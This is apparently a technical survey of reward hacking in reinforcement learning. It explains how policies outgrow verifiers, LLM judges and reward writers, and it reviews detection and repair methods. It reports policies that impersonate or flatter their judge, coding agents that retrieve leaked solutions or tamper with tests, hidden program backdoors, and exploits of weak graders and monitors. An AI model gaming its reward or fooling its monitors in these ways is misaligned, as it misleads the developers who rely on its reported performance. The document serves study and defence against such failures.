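A proof checker such as Lean is as reliable on a strong policy's proofs as on a weak one's. Most verifiers and reviewers are not like this, so training can take a policy to a point where their verdicts no longer help it improve. Whether a policy has reached that point depends on the verifier's discrimination, its true-positive rate $t$ minus its false-positive rate $e$. If the policy's accuracy is $p$, the share of all outputs that the verifier accepts is

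$$a = p\,t + (1-p)\,e$$

Suppose accuracy stays at 0.6 and the true-positive rate at 0.9, while training raises the false-positive rate from 0.3 to 0.85.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are correct | 82% | 61% |

The average reward has risen by a third with no gain in correctness. Improving correctness now also raises the reward by less. If the policy gets one more output in a hundred right, acceptance rises by $t-e$ percentage points, which is 0.6 points before and 0.05 after. A one-point rise in the false-positive rate adds $1-p$, or 0.4 points, in both cases. Improving correctness by one point therefore raises acceptance more than the same rise in the false-positive rate at first, but only an eighth as much afterward. How fast the policy learns to do either also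 depends on how hard it is to learn.

A policy has outgrown a verifier or reviewer when the verifier's or reviewer's discrimination on its current outputs is close to zero. This can happen even if the policy is not the more capable one. In Zhou's self-judging experiment, the same model was both policy and judge, and its discrimination still fell to 0.06.

A policy can also outgrow the reward without outgrowing the reward's writer. Suppose every date function the policy now writes passes the five tests, but half of the functions ignore leap days. The tests can no longer separate good functions from bad ones. A writer who merely forgot about leap years can still see the difference on sight and repair the tests. But if the remaining mistakes all concern the year 1900, and the writer believes 1900 was a leap year, the writer can't recognize them, and the policy has outgrown the writer as well.

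### Capability gap or judge quality

There are two accounts of how soon this happens. On what Wang calls the gap account, it depends on the difference in capability between the policy and the judge. On the judge account, it depends on the judge's own error rate, so a poor judge fails early against almost any policy.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give a mathematical version of the gap account. They treat oversight as a game and use the Elo formula for rating chess players. If $E_G$ is the overseer's rating at a task and $E_H$ is the rating of the model it oversees, the overseer wins with probability

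$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer wins 50% of the time against an opponent with the same rating, and about 9% of the time when it is rated 400 points lower. As a model's general ability increases, its rating at the task stays flat until it is capable enough to attempt the task, then rises linearly, and flattens again when further gains in ability no longer help.

The slope of that line can differ between the two roles. Suppose 100 points of general ability add 20 points to the overseer's rating at a task and 100 points to the other model's. If the two start level at the task and each gains 200 general points, the gap in their general ability doesn't change, but the overseer falls 160 points behind at the task and wins only 28% of the time.

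Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes from four games between language models. In a debate game where a judge had to pick the honest side, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. In another game, one model hid a backdoor (a deliberate flaw) in a program and a second model inspected it. Capability helped the attacker more than the inspector, but only because stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked. Those working backdoors were no harder to detect than the ones weaker models wrote.

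Engels and colleagues then considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees the next. For a total gap of 400 general points, they estimated that oversight had a 52% chance of success in debate and between 9% and 14% in the other three games. The models in these games were instructed to play a role and had not been trained against the overseer.

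In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against a weaker judge. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The judge could solve about two thirds of the competition-style mathematics problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

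Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. A policy trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily; this correlation is zero exactly when discrimination is zero. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions from the policy trained with the judge contained commentary posing as the judge or another participant. Other solutions used an authoritative tone or declared the problem flawed.

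When Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to 50 words, the policy began exploiting the judge sooner. This fits the gap account and the judge account equally well, because the change both widened the gap and made the judge worse.

Kenton and colleagues also slowed the exploitation without changing the judge. They had the policy also act as a critic, which earned reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. When the judge had a critique to read, its verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and largely held. The pace of exploitation therefore also depends on what the judge reads. But the critic introduced a new weakness, because in early trials without a word limit it won on almost every problem by writing long critiques, which the judge tended to believe.

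### Crossing policies with judges

To separate the two accounts, an experiment has to vary the gap and the judge's quality independently. Wang tried this by pairing the two small policies (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) with eight judges, for 12 pairings in all. Before training, Wang measured each judge's quality as the probability that it would score a random correct answer above a random wrong one, and set its threshold to accept 80% of correct answers.

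Three of the judges were about 15 or 16 times the size of the smaller policy.

| Judge | Size relative to policy | Quality before training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.5 | 0.89 | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.4 | 0.84 | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 14.9 | 0.83 | 27% | 89% |

A large size advantage did not protect any of the judges, and three with nearly the same advantage ended with very different false-positive rates. Across all 12 pairings, the better a judge was before training, the less its false-positive rate tended to rise (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the capability gap was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero.

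Wang had also chosen two comparisons before running most of the experiment. In one, a 3-billion-parameter judge scored the smaller policy and a 7-billion-parameter judge scored the larger one. The first judge was further ahead of its policy in both size and measured skill, so if the gap account were right, its false-positive rate should have taken at least as long to rise. Instead, the rate rose 30% of the way to 100% after about 17 updates, compared with 45 for the other judge. The second comparison gave a similar result, with 14 updates against about 23.

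These results favour the judge account but aren't conclusive. Wang calculated the gap from the judge's quality and the policy's accuracy. With only two policies, the two measures rose and fell together across most of the pairings. The interval for the difference between their correlations reached zero.

Holding the judge fixed and changing the policy tests the gap account more directly, and the results were mixed. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy covered half the distance to a 100% false-positive rate about twice as fast as the smaller one, as the account predicts, but it was no faster to cover 30% of the distance. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy was slower to cover 30%. Mahmoud and colleagues kept one weak verifier, used policies of up to 32 billion parameters, and saw similar rises at every policy size.

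The gap account is mainly a warning about judges that are weaker than the policy, but Wang tested only one judge with fewer parameters than its policy, and that judge could solve about as many of the problems as the policy. It failed about as quickly as a judge of the policy's own size. Both ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer, so they could not differ much in how badly they failed. For a policy that is clearly ahead of its judge, the evidence still comes from Kenton and colleagues' experiment, in which the gap and the judge's quality changed together. *Variation in Verification* gives another reason to expect some effect of the gap, since nearly every verifier accepted more wrong answers from stronger models even though nobody had trained those models against it.

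A developer can act on the judge account more easily. It implies that measuring a judge's errors before training is more informative than comparing parameter counts, and that "use a bigger model as the judge" is incomplete advice.

### How much a nearly correct policy can exploit

As a policy improves, it makes fewer mistakes, so a faulty judge has fewer wrong outputs to over-credit. Zhou turned this into a bound on how far acceptance can exceed accuracy. Subtracting $p$ from the formula for acceptance gives

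$$a - p = (1-p)\,e - p\,(1-t) \;\le\; 1-p$$

The first term counts wrong outputs that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct outputs that it rejects. The difference is largest when the judge accepts everything, and then it equals the share of wrong outputs. In the worked case, acceptance ended 0.28 above accuracy. The gap could not have been more than 0.4, because accuracy was 0.6.

Zhou compared the bound with the excess that remained after training.

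| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible excess | Excess after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, arithmetic without reasoning | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| Qwen3 8B, arithmetic without reasoning | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| Qwen3 4B, arithmetic with reasoning | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| Qwen3 4B, common misconceptions | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

Training used up more than 90% of the available room for things to go wrong where accuracy was low, but little went wrong on average where accuracy was high, because there was little room for it.

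This offers limited reassurance, because developers rarely train on tasks that a policy nearly always gets right. Under GRPO, a group of outputs with equal rewards provides no learning signal, so developers replace mastered tasks with harder ones. A task that yields one success in 64 attempts leaves room for an excess of 98 points. Raising the difficulty each time the policy improves restores most of this room. Zhou places the danger at the policy's "capability frontier", where accuracy is naturally low.

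Selection alone, without further training, can exploit a judge's errors on tasks that are hard to judge. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems and then judge them itself. With one program per problem, the model's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. When the model picked its favourite of the 16, the gap grew to 59 points, but the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

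The bound also depends on the policy's accuracy, which a bad reward can lower. One of the judges that Wang's policies fooled most thoroughly, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, initially accepted 62% of the smaller policy's answers to held-out problems, when 33% were correct. After 150 updates, it accepted essentially all of them, and 2% were correct. The largest possible excess of acceptance over accuracy had grown from 67 points to 98, and the policy had reached that limit.

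The bound also doesn't help a team that cares about rare, serious failures. If a policy is right 95% of the time and its judge accepts every output, the excess is only 5 points, even though the judge catches none of the mistakes. And the team can't calculate the bound from the judge's verdicts, because it requires the policy's true accuracy.

### Correct work that the writer rejects

Discrimination can also fall because a verifier rejects correct outputs. This becomes more likely when a policy starts to solve problems that the writer got wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, with both the problems and the answers supplied by specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and other tools, solved 49.

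Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. They went back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases. Astra failed only one problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved it.

This problem grows as the policy improves, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the answer key for 1,000 problems is wrong on 50 of them, the policy makes mistakes equally often on all problems, and the verifier rejects every answer that differs from the key. For simplicity, assume also that the policy's mistakes never match the key's.

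| Policy's true accuracy | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Share of rejections that are correct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 200 | 17% |
| 98% | 49 | 20 | 71% |

The key has not changed, but with the stronger policy, most rejections are the writer's mistakes. A reviewer who still reads a rejection as a sign of a weak policy will usually be wrong.

In training, such a key can also reward the writer's mistake. If the writer of the date tests believes that 28 February to 1 March 1900 is 2 days, a test with that expected value fails the correct function and passes one that treats every fourth year as a leap year. The test's discrimination is −1, so GRPO will push the policy towards the writer's mistake whenever a group contains both functions. If the policy never makes that mistake, the whole group fails and the policy learns nothing from it.

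A grader can wrongly reject an answer even when the policy has not outgrown its writer's ability to judge. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six physics benchmarks. For three that draw on published exercises, they examined 152 cases in which the benchmark had marked the model wrong, and in 148 the fault lay with the benchmark or its grader. Many of these faults were crude. One grader gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because its key had the same quantity written as $\sqrt{6}P/18$. Some questions left out an assumption that the answer required. Any competent physicist could recognise such faults when shown them, so they are unforeseen errors.

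After the auditors repaired or removed faulty questions and regraded the answers, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% on one set of expert-written questions and from 61% to 87% on another. The scores before and after the audit cover somewhat different questions, because the audit removed some. For four of the six benchmarks, including the three with the 152 cases, the auditors looked only at questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by the model, so they could find correct work that it had rejected but not wrong work that it had accepted.

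The same imbalance affects anyone who reviews a reward. When a strong model's answer is rejected for not matching the key, reviewers have a reason to look again, as the physicists did, but nothing prompts them to recheck a wrong answer that matches the key or persuades the judge. A history of corrections in the policy's favour is therefore weak evidence that the policy's accepted work is sound.

### Whether a fixed reward can last

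*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on coding agents by Alibaba's Qwen Team, makes the broader claim that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". It argues that every test, rubric or judge only approximates what the user wants, and that continued optimisation leads the policy to exploit the difference. The evidence comes from several kinds of task.

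Agents making bug fixes and similar changes to real software were rewarded for passing a set of tests. The team had already closed known leaks, for example by deleting later versions of each project that contained the fix. In later training runs, agents that searched the project's history or tampered with the tests passed less often than average. But 4% of attempts retrieved material containing the solution from elsewhere, and these passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

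The team then trained one policy on the tests alone and another with a monitor that read each attempt's full log and penalised suspicious access to information. Averaged over three versions of SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software changes, the results were:

| | Tests alone | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
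| Passed without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The first policy looks better on tests alone. Late in its training, its pass rate could stay high while passes without a shortcut fell sharply. The monitored policy avoided this decline, but the monitor that penalised shortcuts was also used to measure them, so passes that used shortcuts it missed would have counted as clean. The team reduced this risk by having an agent review new attempts during training and add the shortcuts it found to the monitor's list.

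For web pages, the fixed reward was a judge that read the code and looked at screenshots. Policies trained on it wrote longer and longer code, which raised the score. A judge that operated the page in a browser led to better test results, and code length stayed stable.

In the third case, writing whole projects from a description, the reward can fail even if the policy does not exploit it. The Qwen Team notes that when an evaluator gives every output a low score, rewards barely vary and learning stalls, even if each criticism is justified. They expect an evaluator tuned on weak policies to have the same trouble telling strong outputs apart, but they did not test this by training successively stronger policies against one evaluator.

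The paper doesn't include that experiment. It shows particular fixed rewards failing during particular training runs, which supports the claim that those rewards were useful for only a limited time, but not that every fixed reward is. A Sudoku checker or Lean's check of a formal proof stays reliable as policies improve. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide every interesting question about the behaviour of every possible program. The theorem doesn't rule out reliable checks for a particular task, and it applies equally to weak and strong policies. The general claim is most convincing for the tasks the paper covers, where nobody can fully specify what the user wants.

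*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, suggests that carefully built verifiers can resist exploits for a while. Agents attempted exploits, some spanning more than 30 steps, on 15 of 20 audited tasks, but none earned reward. However, these agents were being evaluated, not trained. Training against the same verifiers would reinforce the first exploit that worked.

The software experiments are clearer evidence that policies can outgrow a reward than that they can outgrow its writer. The tests could not detect that an agent had downloaded the solution because they examined only the finished code, but anyone who reads about the download in a log will see what happened. The physics problems come much closer to the limit of what a writer can judge, because the experts' own answers were wrong.

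### Signs that a policy has outgrown its writer

Some signs are detectable only with gold labels, which are correctness labels from a source more trustworthy than the reward. Others are visible in the outputs and verdicts.

| Sign | Gold labels needed? |
|---|---|
| The writer or judge accepts wrong outputs almost as often as correct ones | Yes |
| Reward rises while accuracy stays flat or falls | Yes |
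| The policy solves more of the tasks than the writer or judge can | Yes |
| Careful rechecks of rejected work favour the policy | Yes, and the rechecks supply them |
| Outputs imitate or address the judge | No |
| The judge's explanations become shorter | No |
| Outputs grow longer without doing more | No |
| Shortcuts account for more of the passes | No, but it takes logs of the agent's actions |
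| Nearly every output gets the same score | No |

Only the first sign directly measures whether the policy has outgrown the writer's judgment, and it doesn't need many labels. With 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs from the current policy, the standard error of discrimination in the worked case is about 0.055 before training and 0.05 after, small enough to tell 0.6 from 0.05. The outputs must be recent, since a sample from the start of training would still give 0.6. The labels must also be better than the writer's judgment. The physicists' original answers would have seemed a good source of gold labels, but several were wrong.

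Signs that need no labels are easier to collect but ambiguous. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 as its checking became more superficial. But with the weakened judge, explanations shortened in every version of the training, including the one with two rounds of debate, where the judge deteriorated least. Identical scores can mean that the judge has stopped distinguishing good answers from bad or that the policy has mastered the task. A sudden rise in answers that imitate the judge is harder to explain innocently, but a policy whose wrong answers are merely tidy and plausible, as in Zhou's experiment, would not show this sign.

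A developer without gold labels also has no way to tell when to stop training. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained against the judge was at its best partway through training, but its reward kept rising afterward. They could find the peak only because mathematics problems have known answers, and a developer who had such answers for every task would have little reason to train against a judge.

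## Checks that draw on information the writer lacked

Developers rarely have known answers for every task, but they often have information that the reward's writer did not use, such as a working solution, correctness labels for a sample of outputs, or the judge's own attempt at the problem. A check that uses this information can expose errors that more training records or another panel of judges would miss, but it does not help where the information is missing or wrong.

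### Attacking the reward before training

A developer can look for reward errors before any policy has learned to exploit them. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested verifiers by fuzzing, a software-testing method that runs a program on many deliberately awkward inputs. The inputs were outputs that a policy might produce. Ray listed kinds of output, such as an answer that contradicts itself or a program that only handles the visible tests, and generated examples of each for simple tasks, labelling every example as correct or incorrect. When a verifier accepts an example labelled incorrect, the developer has found an over-crediting error and an output that exploits it.

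Ray tried this on verifiers with deliberate bugs. One verifier read the first number in a response as the final answer and accepted 83% of wrong outputs to mathematics problems. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%, rejecting contradictory answers made no further difference, and comparing numbers more strictly removed the rest. Because Ray planted the bugs, these figures don't measure how common such errors are. But some of the bugs took little search to exploit. With a fixed pool of outputs, two tries were enough to find an exploit of the mathematics verifier in 94 of 100 trials.

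Existing tools gave results that were harder to interpret. The open-source answer checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs. In all 10, the right number appeared in the text but was not marked as the final answer. Whether accepting them is an error depends on what the task asked for. jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong outputs, but only because it could not read any of them. A low false-positive rate therefore means little unless the verifier also accepts correct outputs in the same format.

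The labels matter as much as the attacks. Suppose the writer who thinks every fourth year is a leap year tests a function with the same mistake on random pairs of dates between 1850 and 2050. The function will get more than a third of the pairs wrong, because one date falls before the end of February 1900 and the other after it. The writer will accept all of these wrong answers when checking by hand, but comparing them with a standard date library will reveal the mistake within a few pairs, even though the writer has never heard of the exception for 1900.

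Attacks therefore find unforeseen errors more easily than blind spots. An attack provides an example, which is all the writer needs to recognize an unforeseen error, but recognizing a blind spot also requires a correct verdict from someone or something that doesn't share the writer's mistake.

Learned reward models have no code to inspect for bugs of this kind. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes an automated search for features that these models wrongly reward. A language model reads sampled responses with their scores and proposes features that might raise the score. Other models rewrite responses to add or remove one feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average reward but a more capable judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers responses without it. The search then tests variations of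 the most promising candidates.

They ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time. Of 17 candidate biases, 10 held up on new prompts. One was a higher score for answers about politics that had three spaces between words. One sampled answer happened to contain a typo, so the search started from spelling mistakes, which lowered the score, and reached spacing through later variations. The reward model also gave higher scores to answers with invented details about made-up events, although the judge preferred those answers only 16% of the time.

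The search gets its added information from the judge's preferences, so it can't flag a bias that the judge shares. The researchers expect the choice of judge to matter little because people would clearly dislike the biases they found. But the judge was right about those biases, so they aren't evidence about any that it shares.

The search can also miss rare features. In a test with planted biases, its first step was most likely to propose the right feature when a good share of the sampled responses had it and a good share did not. A real bias may never affect a policy that doesn't produce the feature, so exposure is worth estimating separately.

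Finding a reward model's biases can help fix them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identifies six suspected biases from 50 pairs of responses, including preferences for padding and for prestigious-sounding language. Reward models trained on data built from these findings scored higher on two tests of such weaknesses.

Controls can expose errors in a measurement, just as attacks can expose errors in a reward. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent weeks interpreting differences in accuracy between ways of training models to reason in Greek. Then they retrained one model, changing only the random seed, and its score moved by 7.7 points, more than any of those differences. When they later used reinforcement learning, they also ran it with random rewards. The share of answers that ignored the requested format fell from 24% to 2.5% under the real reward and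 stayed flat under the random one, which is good evidence that the real reward caused the improvement.

### Running a repair before trusting it

A successful attack usually leads to a new test, and the new test can be wrong too. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Each task comes with tests and a reference fix, which is the project's own solution. An attacking model tried to write changes that passed the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing change and the reference fix on the same extra inputs and counted a task as exploitable only if their behaviour differed.

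| Attacker | Exploitable tasks | Exploitable on an input the problem report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing any of the reference fix | 32% | 10% |

The rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests, so a low rate from a weak attacker is little evidence that the tests are sound. The middle column may also include valid alternative solutions, which is why the last column is stricter. When the attacker saw none of the reference fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" turned out to be that fix. Without comparing them to the reference fix, an auditor would have counted them as evidence against the tests.

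Rajan next had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the exploits and ran each test on the reference fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the correct fix. One had the wrong import path, for instance, and another required the opposite of the function's documented behavior. Adding such a test to a reward would withhold credit from correct work.

Asking a judge whether the tests worked was a poor substitute for running them. The judge decided 92 times that a test blocked an exploit, and running the code could settle 61 of these cases. The judge was right in 31 of the 61. In another 14, the reference fix failed the test, and in the other 16, both the fix and the exploit passed. In one set of repairs, the judge reported that 7 of 8 exploitable tasks were fixed, but running the tests confirmed only 1.

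A repair test therefore has to be one that the reference solution passes and the exploit fails. Suppose a model writes a test for the leap-day gap, from 28 February to 1 March 2024, but gives the expected result as 1 instead of 2. The correct function fails this test and the faulty one passes. Both functions pass a test from 1 March to 8 March 2024, so that test doesn't block the exploit. Running each test on both functions takes seconds and reveals either mistake.

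This rule also works on a larger scale. Rajan looked at outputs that had entered the training data of an open coding model because they passed their tests. One contained special code to skip the exact element of a nested data structure that a test checked. Models reviewing these outputs identified 324 wrong fixes, and for 290 of them Rajan obtained a test that the reference passed and the wrong fix failed.

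The quality of the reference limits this check. In 15 cases, the agent's output followed the written description of the problem more closely than the reference fix did, so agreement with the reference would have been the wrong standard. If the same model wrote the reference and the tests, both can also contain the same mistakes.

Attacks and comparisons with a reference can find different errors in the same graders. Rajan gave an attacking agent up to an hour on each of a set of scientific tasks. The agent finished with 61 graders and passed none of them. Rajan also took the reference solutions' outputs for 40 tasks and corrupted them by adding noise, changing their scale or shuffling rows. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One gave full reward to tables missing their main values, because it checked only the number of rows and one other column. The attacks had found none of these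 five errors, since an attacker looks for a shortcut rather than a column the grader never reads.

### Making the judge answer first

The judge itself can supply some of the missing information. Zhou's judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers when told to recompute each answer and reject anything doubtful. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, which stayed visible throughout, and this false-positive rate fell to 1.2%.

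A short derivation explains why. Let $a$ be the policy's answer, $s$ the judge's own answer and $a^*$ the correct one, and suppose the judge accepts only if $s = a$. If $a$ is wrong and the judge accepts it, then $s$ is wrong as well. Acceptance of a wrong answer can't be more common than mistakes by the judge:

$$P(s = a \mid a \neq a^*) \;\le\; P(s \neq a^* \mid a \neq a^*)$$

The left side is the false-positive rate, and the right side is 1 minus the judge's solving accuracy on the problems the policy got wrong. Zhou's judge solved about 93% of the problems on its own, which gives a ceiling of 0.07. The measured rate was lower still because a false positive requires the judge to make the same mistake as the policy, not just any mistake.

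A developer would normally measure the judge's solving accuracy without showing it another answer. The ceiling then applies only if seeing the policy's answer doesn't influence the judge's own. If a wrong answer does influence it, the judge solves fewer problems in use than it did in the measurement. A false-positive rate above the ceiling therefore shows that the judge isn't answering independently. With the instruction to recompute, the rate was 0.719 against a ceiling of 0.07, so the judge can't have been working out its answers independently.

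The accuracy in the bound is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy gets wrong. These are probably harder than average, so a judge that solves 93% of all problems might solve only 60% of them, and the ceiling would then be 0.40.

When the judge cannot solve a problem, the ceiling rises to 1 and offers no protection. The judge accepts only answers that match its own, so it also rejects every correct answer. If the policy sometimes makes the same mistake as the judge, training reinforces that mistake, as it does with a wrong answer key.

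Zhou found that this effect depended on the judge's ability when judges picked the best of 16 programs. When a judge with 8 billion parameters committed to its own solution first, the gap between its acceptance rate and the true pass rate narrowed from 38 to 23 percentage points. The gap widened from 59 to 64 points for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

The method can also provide the training reward. Zhou repeated the self-judging experiment with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only answers that exactly matched its own. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy barely changed, but even a reward for correct answers had done little better in this set-up.

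The method doesn't carry over directly to essays or open-ended advice, which have no single answer to match. It also helps least when the policy has become more capable than its judge, because the policy's new successes are on problems the judge can't solve.

### Auditing a sample of accepted outputs

The training record alone isn't enough to guarantee a correction that reduces hacks and spares correct outputs, so Moya and colleagues designed one that uses outside labels, called projected audit correction. An audit reveals whether one accepted output is truly correct.

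Let $p_G$ be the probability of a correct output, $p_H$ the probability of a hack, and $p = p_G + p_H$ the probability that the verifier accepts an output. The ordinary update moves the parameters in direction $g$, which raises $p$ fastest. The correction works as follows:

1. Audit accepted outputs and collect the hacks among them.
2. Compute $h$, the direction that would raise the probability of these audited hacks fastest. A step against $h$ makes them rarer.
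3. Remove the part of $h$ that lies along $g$:

$$h_\perp = h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g$$

4. Update the policy in direction $g - \lambda h_\perp$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction.

All outputs depend on the same parameters, so a step directly against $h$ could also make correct outputs rarer. This happened early in one of Moya and colleagues' simulations. Step 3 prevents it by making the correction perpendicular to $g$. A small perpendicular step leaves total acceptance unchanged, so if the correction makes hacks less likely, it makes correct outputs more likely by the same amount.

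The correction must still outweigh the ordinary update. Suppose the ordinary update would raise acceptance by 2 percentage points, 0.5 from correct outputs and 1.5 from hacks.

| Probability moved from hacks to correct outputs | Change in correct outputs | Change in hacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| 1 point | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 points | +2.5 | −0.5 |

Acceptance rises by 2 points in every row, so the reward alone would not reveal which of these had happened.

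The guarantee holds when updates are very small and exact, the verifier accepts every correct output, and the audits cover every hack the policy still produces. To keep hacks rare over longer training, the correction has to stay strong enough as the policy changes. If the verifier rejects some correct outputs, total correctness could fall even while hacks become rarer.

Auditing only some outputs can be enough if making the audited hacks rarer also makes the others rarer. A developer can audit a random sample of accepted outputs and divide each hack's contribution to the update by its chance of selection, so a hack with a one-in-four chance counts four times. The estimated update direction is then right on average. If the chance of selection is very small, these multipliers are large and a single update may point the wrong way.

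Moya and colleagues tested the correction on their digit-replacement task, in which GRPO alone had left 2.2% of outputs correct. With the correction, 97.2% of outputs on test prompts were correct when they audited every accepted output, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

That is a large improvement, but the task suited the method. The model could easily hack the reward by copying the misleading hint in each prompt, so a few audited hacks probably resembled most of the others. Hacks that exploit thousands of small gaps in separate test suites might have much less in common.

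The labels also took no human effort, because a program could check every digit. If each update uses 256 outputs and the verifier accepts half of them, auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs takes 32 labels per update, or 9,600 over 300 updates. If an exploit makes up one in 1,000 accepted outputs, these audits will find an example only about once every 31 updates.

The auditor's knowledge ultimately limits what these checks can catch. An auditor who thinks 1900 was a leap year would label a correct date function a hack, and the resulting correction would train the policy away from that function.

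### Restating the problem in an equivalent form

A developer who doesn't know the right answer may still know a change to the problem that should leave a valid answer valid. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used such a change to expose outputs that passed a logic test without doing the task. Each problem described some trains and their cars and stated which trains were eastbound. The model had to find a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The verifier checked only whether the rule labeled every train in the problem correctly.

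Some models listed each train's label (train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on). The list passes the verifier but contains no general rule. Other outputs looked like rules but picked out the right trains by naming their particular cars, which a hurried reviewer could easily miss.

To detect both, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car in the problem and applied the model's original output to the renamed version. A rule about red cars still works because the renaming doesn't change colours, but a list of the old names fails. The check requires only the output, so an outside auditor can use it on a model whose reasoning and parameters are private.

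On 1,000 problems, GPT-5 nano produced 368 outputs that passed the original check and failed the renamed one, while GPT-5 produced 4. GPT-5 mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. The eight models that Helff and colleagues classed as not trained with verifier rewards produced none, though for OpenAI's models this is presumed. Two of the three OLMo models trained with such rewards also produced none, so this training doesn't always lead to shortcuts.

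Helff and colleagues got better evidence about the cause from a direct experiment, training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that differed only in their verifier. With the original verifier, scores on the original and renamed problems rose together for about 250 updates, then separated, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a possible 10 by 500 updates. When the reward was based on the renamed problems instead, the gap stayed near zero.

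The added information is that names don't matter to the rule. The verifier's writer surely knew this, so they hadn't foreseen the error, and it was simple to fix once someone saw the lists.

A restatement exposes only outputs that depend on what it changes. The ordinary calendar repeats every 400 years, so moving both dates in each of the five date tests by 400 years leaves the expected results unchanged. A function that memorised the five original pairs fails the moved tests, but the function that ignores leap days and the one that treats every fourth year as a leap year still pass them all. Similarly, a rule about red cars that fits the given trains by coincidence also fits the renamed ones.

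### Updating the verifier as the policy changes

A check made before training covers the outputs that someone expected. To cover outputs the policy produces later, a developer can revise the verifier during training. Alibaba's Qwen Team did this by adding newly found shortcuts to its monitor's list. In *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) built VeriFine, which revises its verifier during the training of models that explain and plan driving manoeuvres.

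In VeriFine, a judge scores each explanation by a rubric, without a human-written answer to compare it with. A second judge, which has human annotations, tracks the policy's progress on a fixed set of scenes. When progress stalls or the two judges' scores diverge, the system selects the newest policy's outputs on which the first judge is uncertain or inconsistent, and people score them. An agent revises the rubric to fit these scores and returns disputed cases to the reviewers, who can correct the rubric or change their own scores. Earlier cases stay in the collection so that a revision doesn't undo previous repairs.

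For each round, the researchers trained a policy from the same starting model with the same budget. The second judge's score for its explanations rose from 60.6 before training to 67.3 with the first version of the rubric judge and 71.6 with the third. The score was 67.7 after training with a fixed judge that could see human annotations. Better explanations didn't bring much better driving. The average error of the planned path rose from 2.14 to 2.18 metres in the first round and ended at 2.12 metres after the third.

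This process repeatedly requires human work. Experts choose and check the fixed scenes, annotators supply the reference reasoning, and reviewers score new cases and settle disputes each time the system requests a review. A single round of labels would go out of date because each revision needs outputs from the latest policy. The process is also designed to produce agreement between people and the agent, and they can agree on a mistake.

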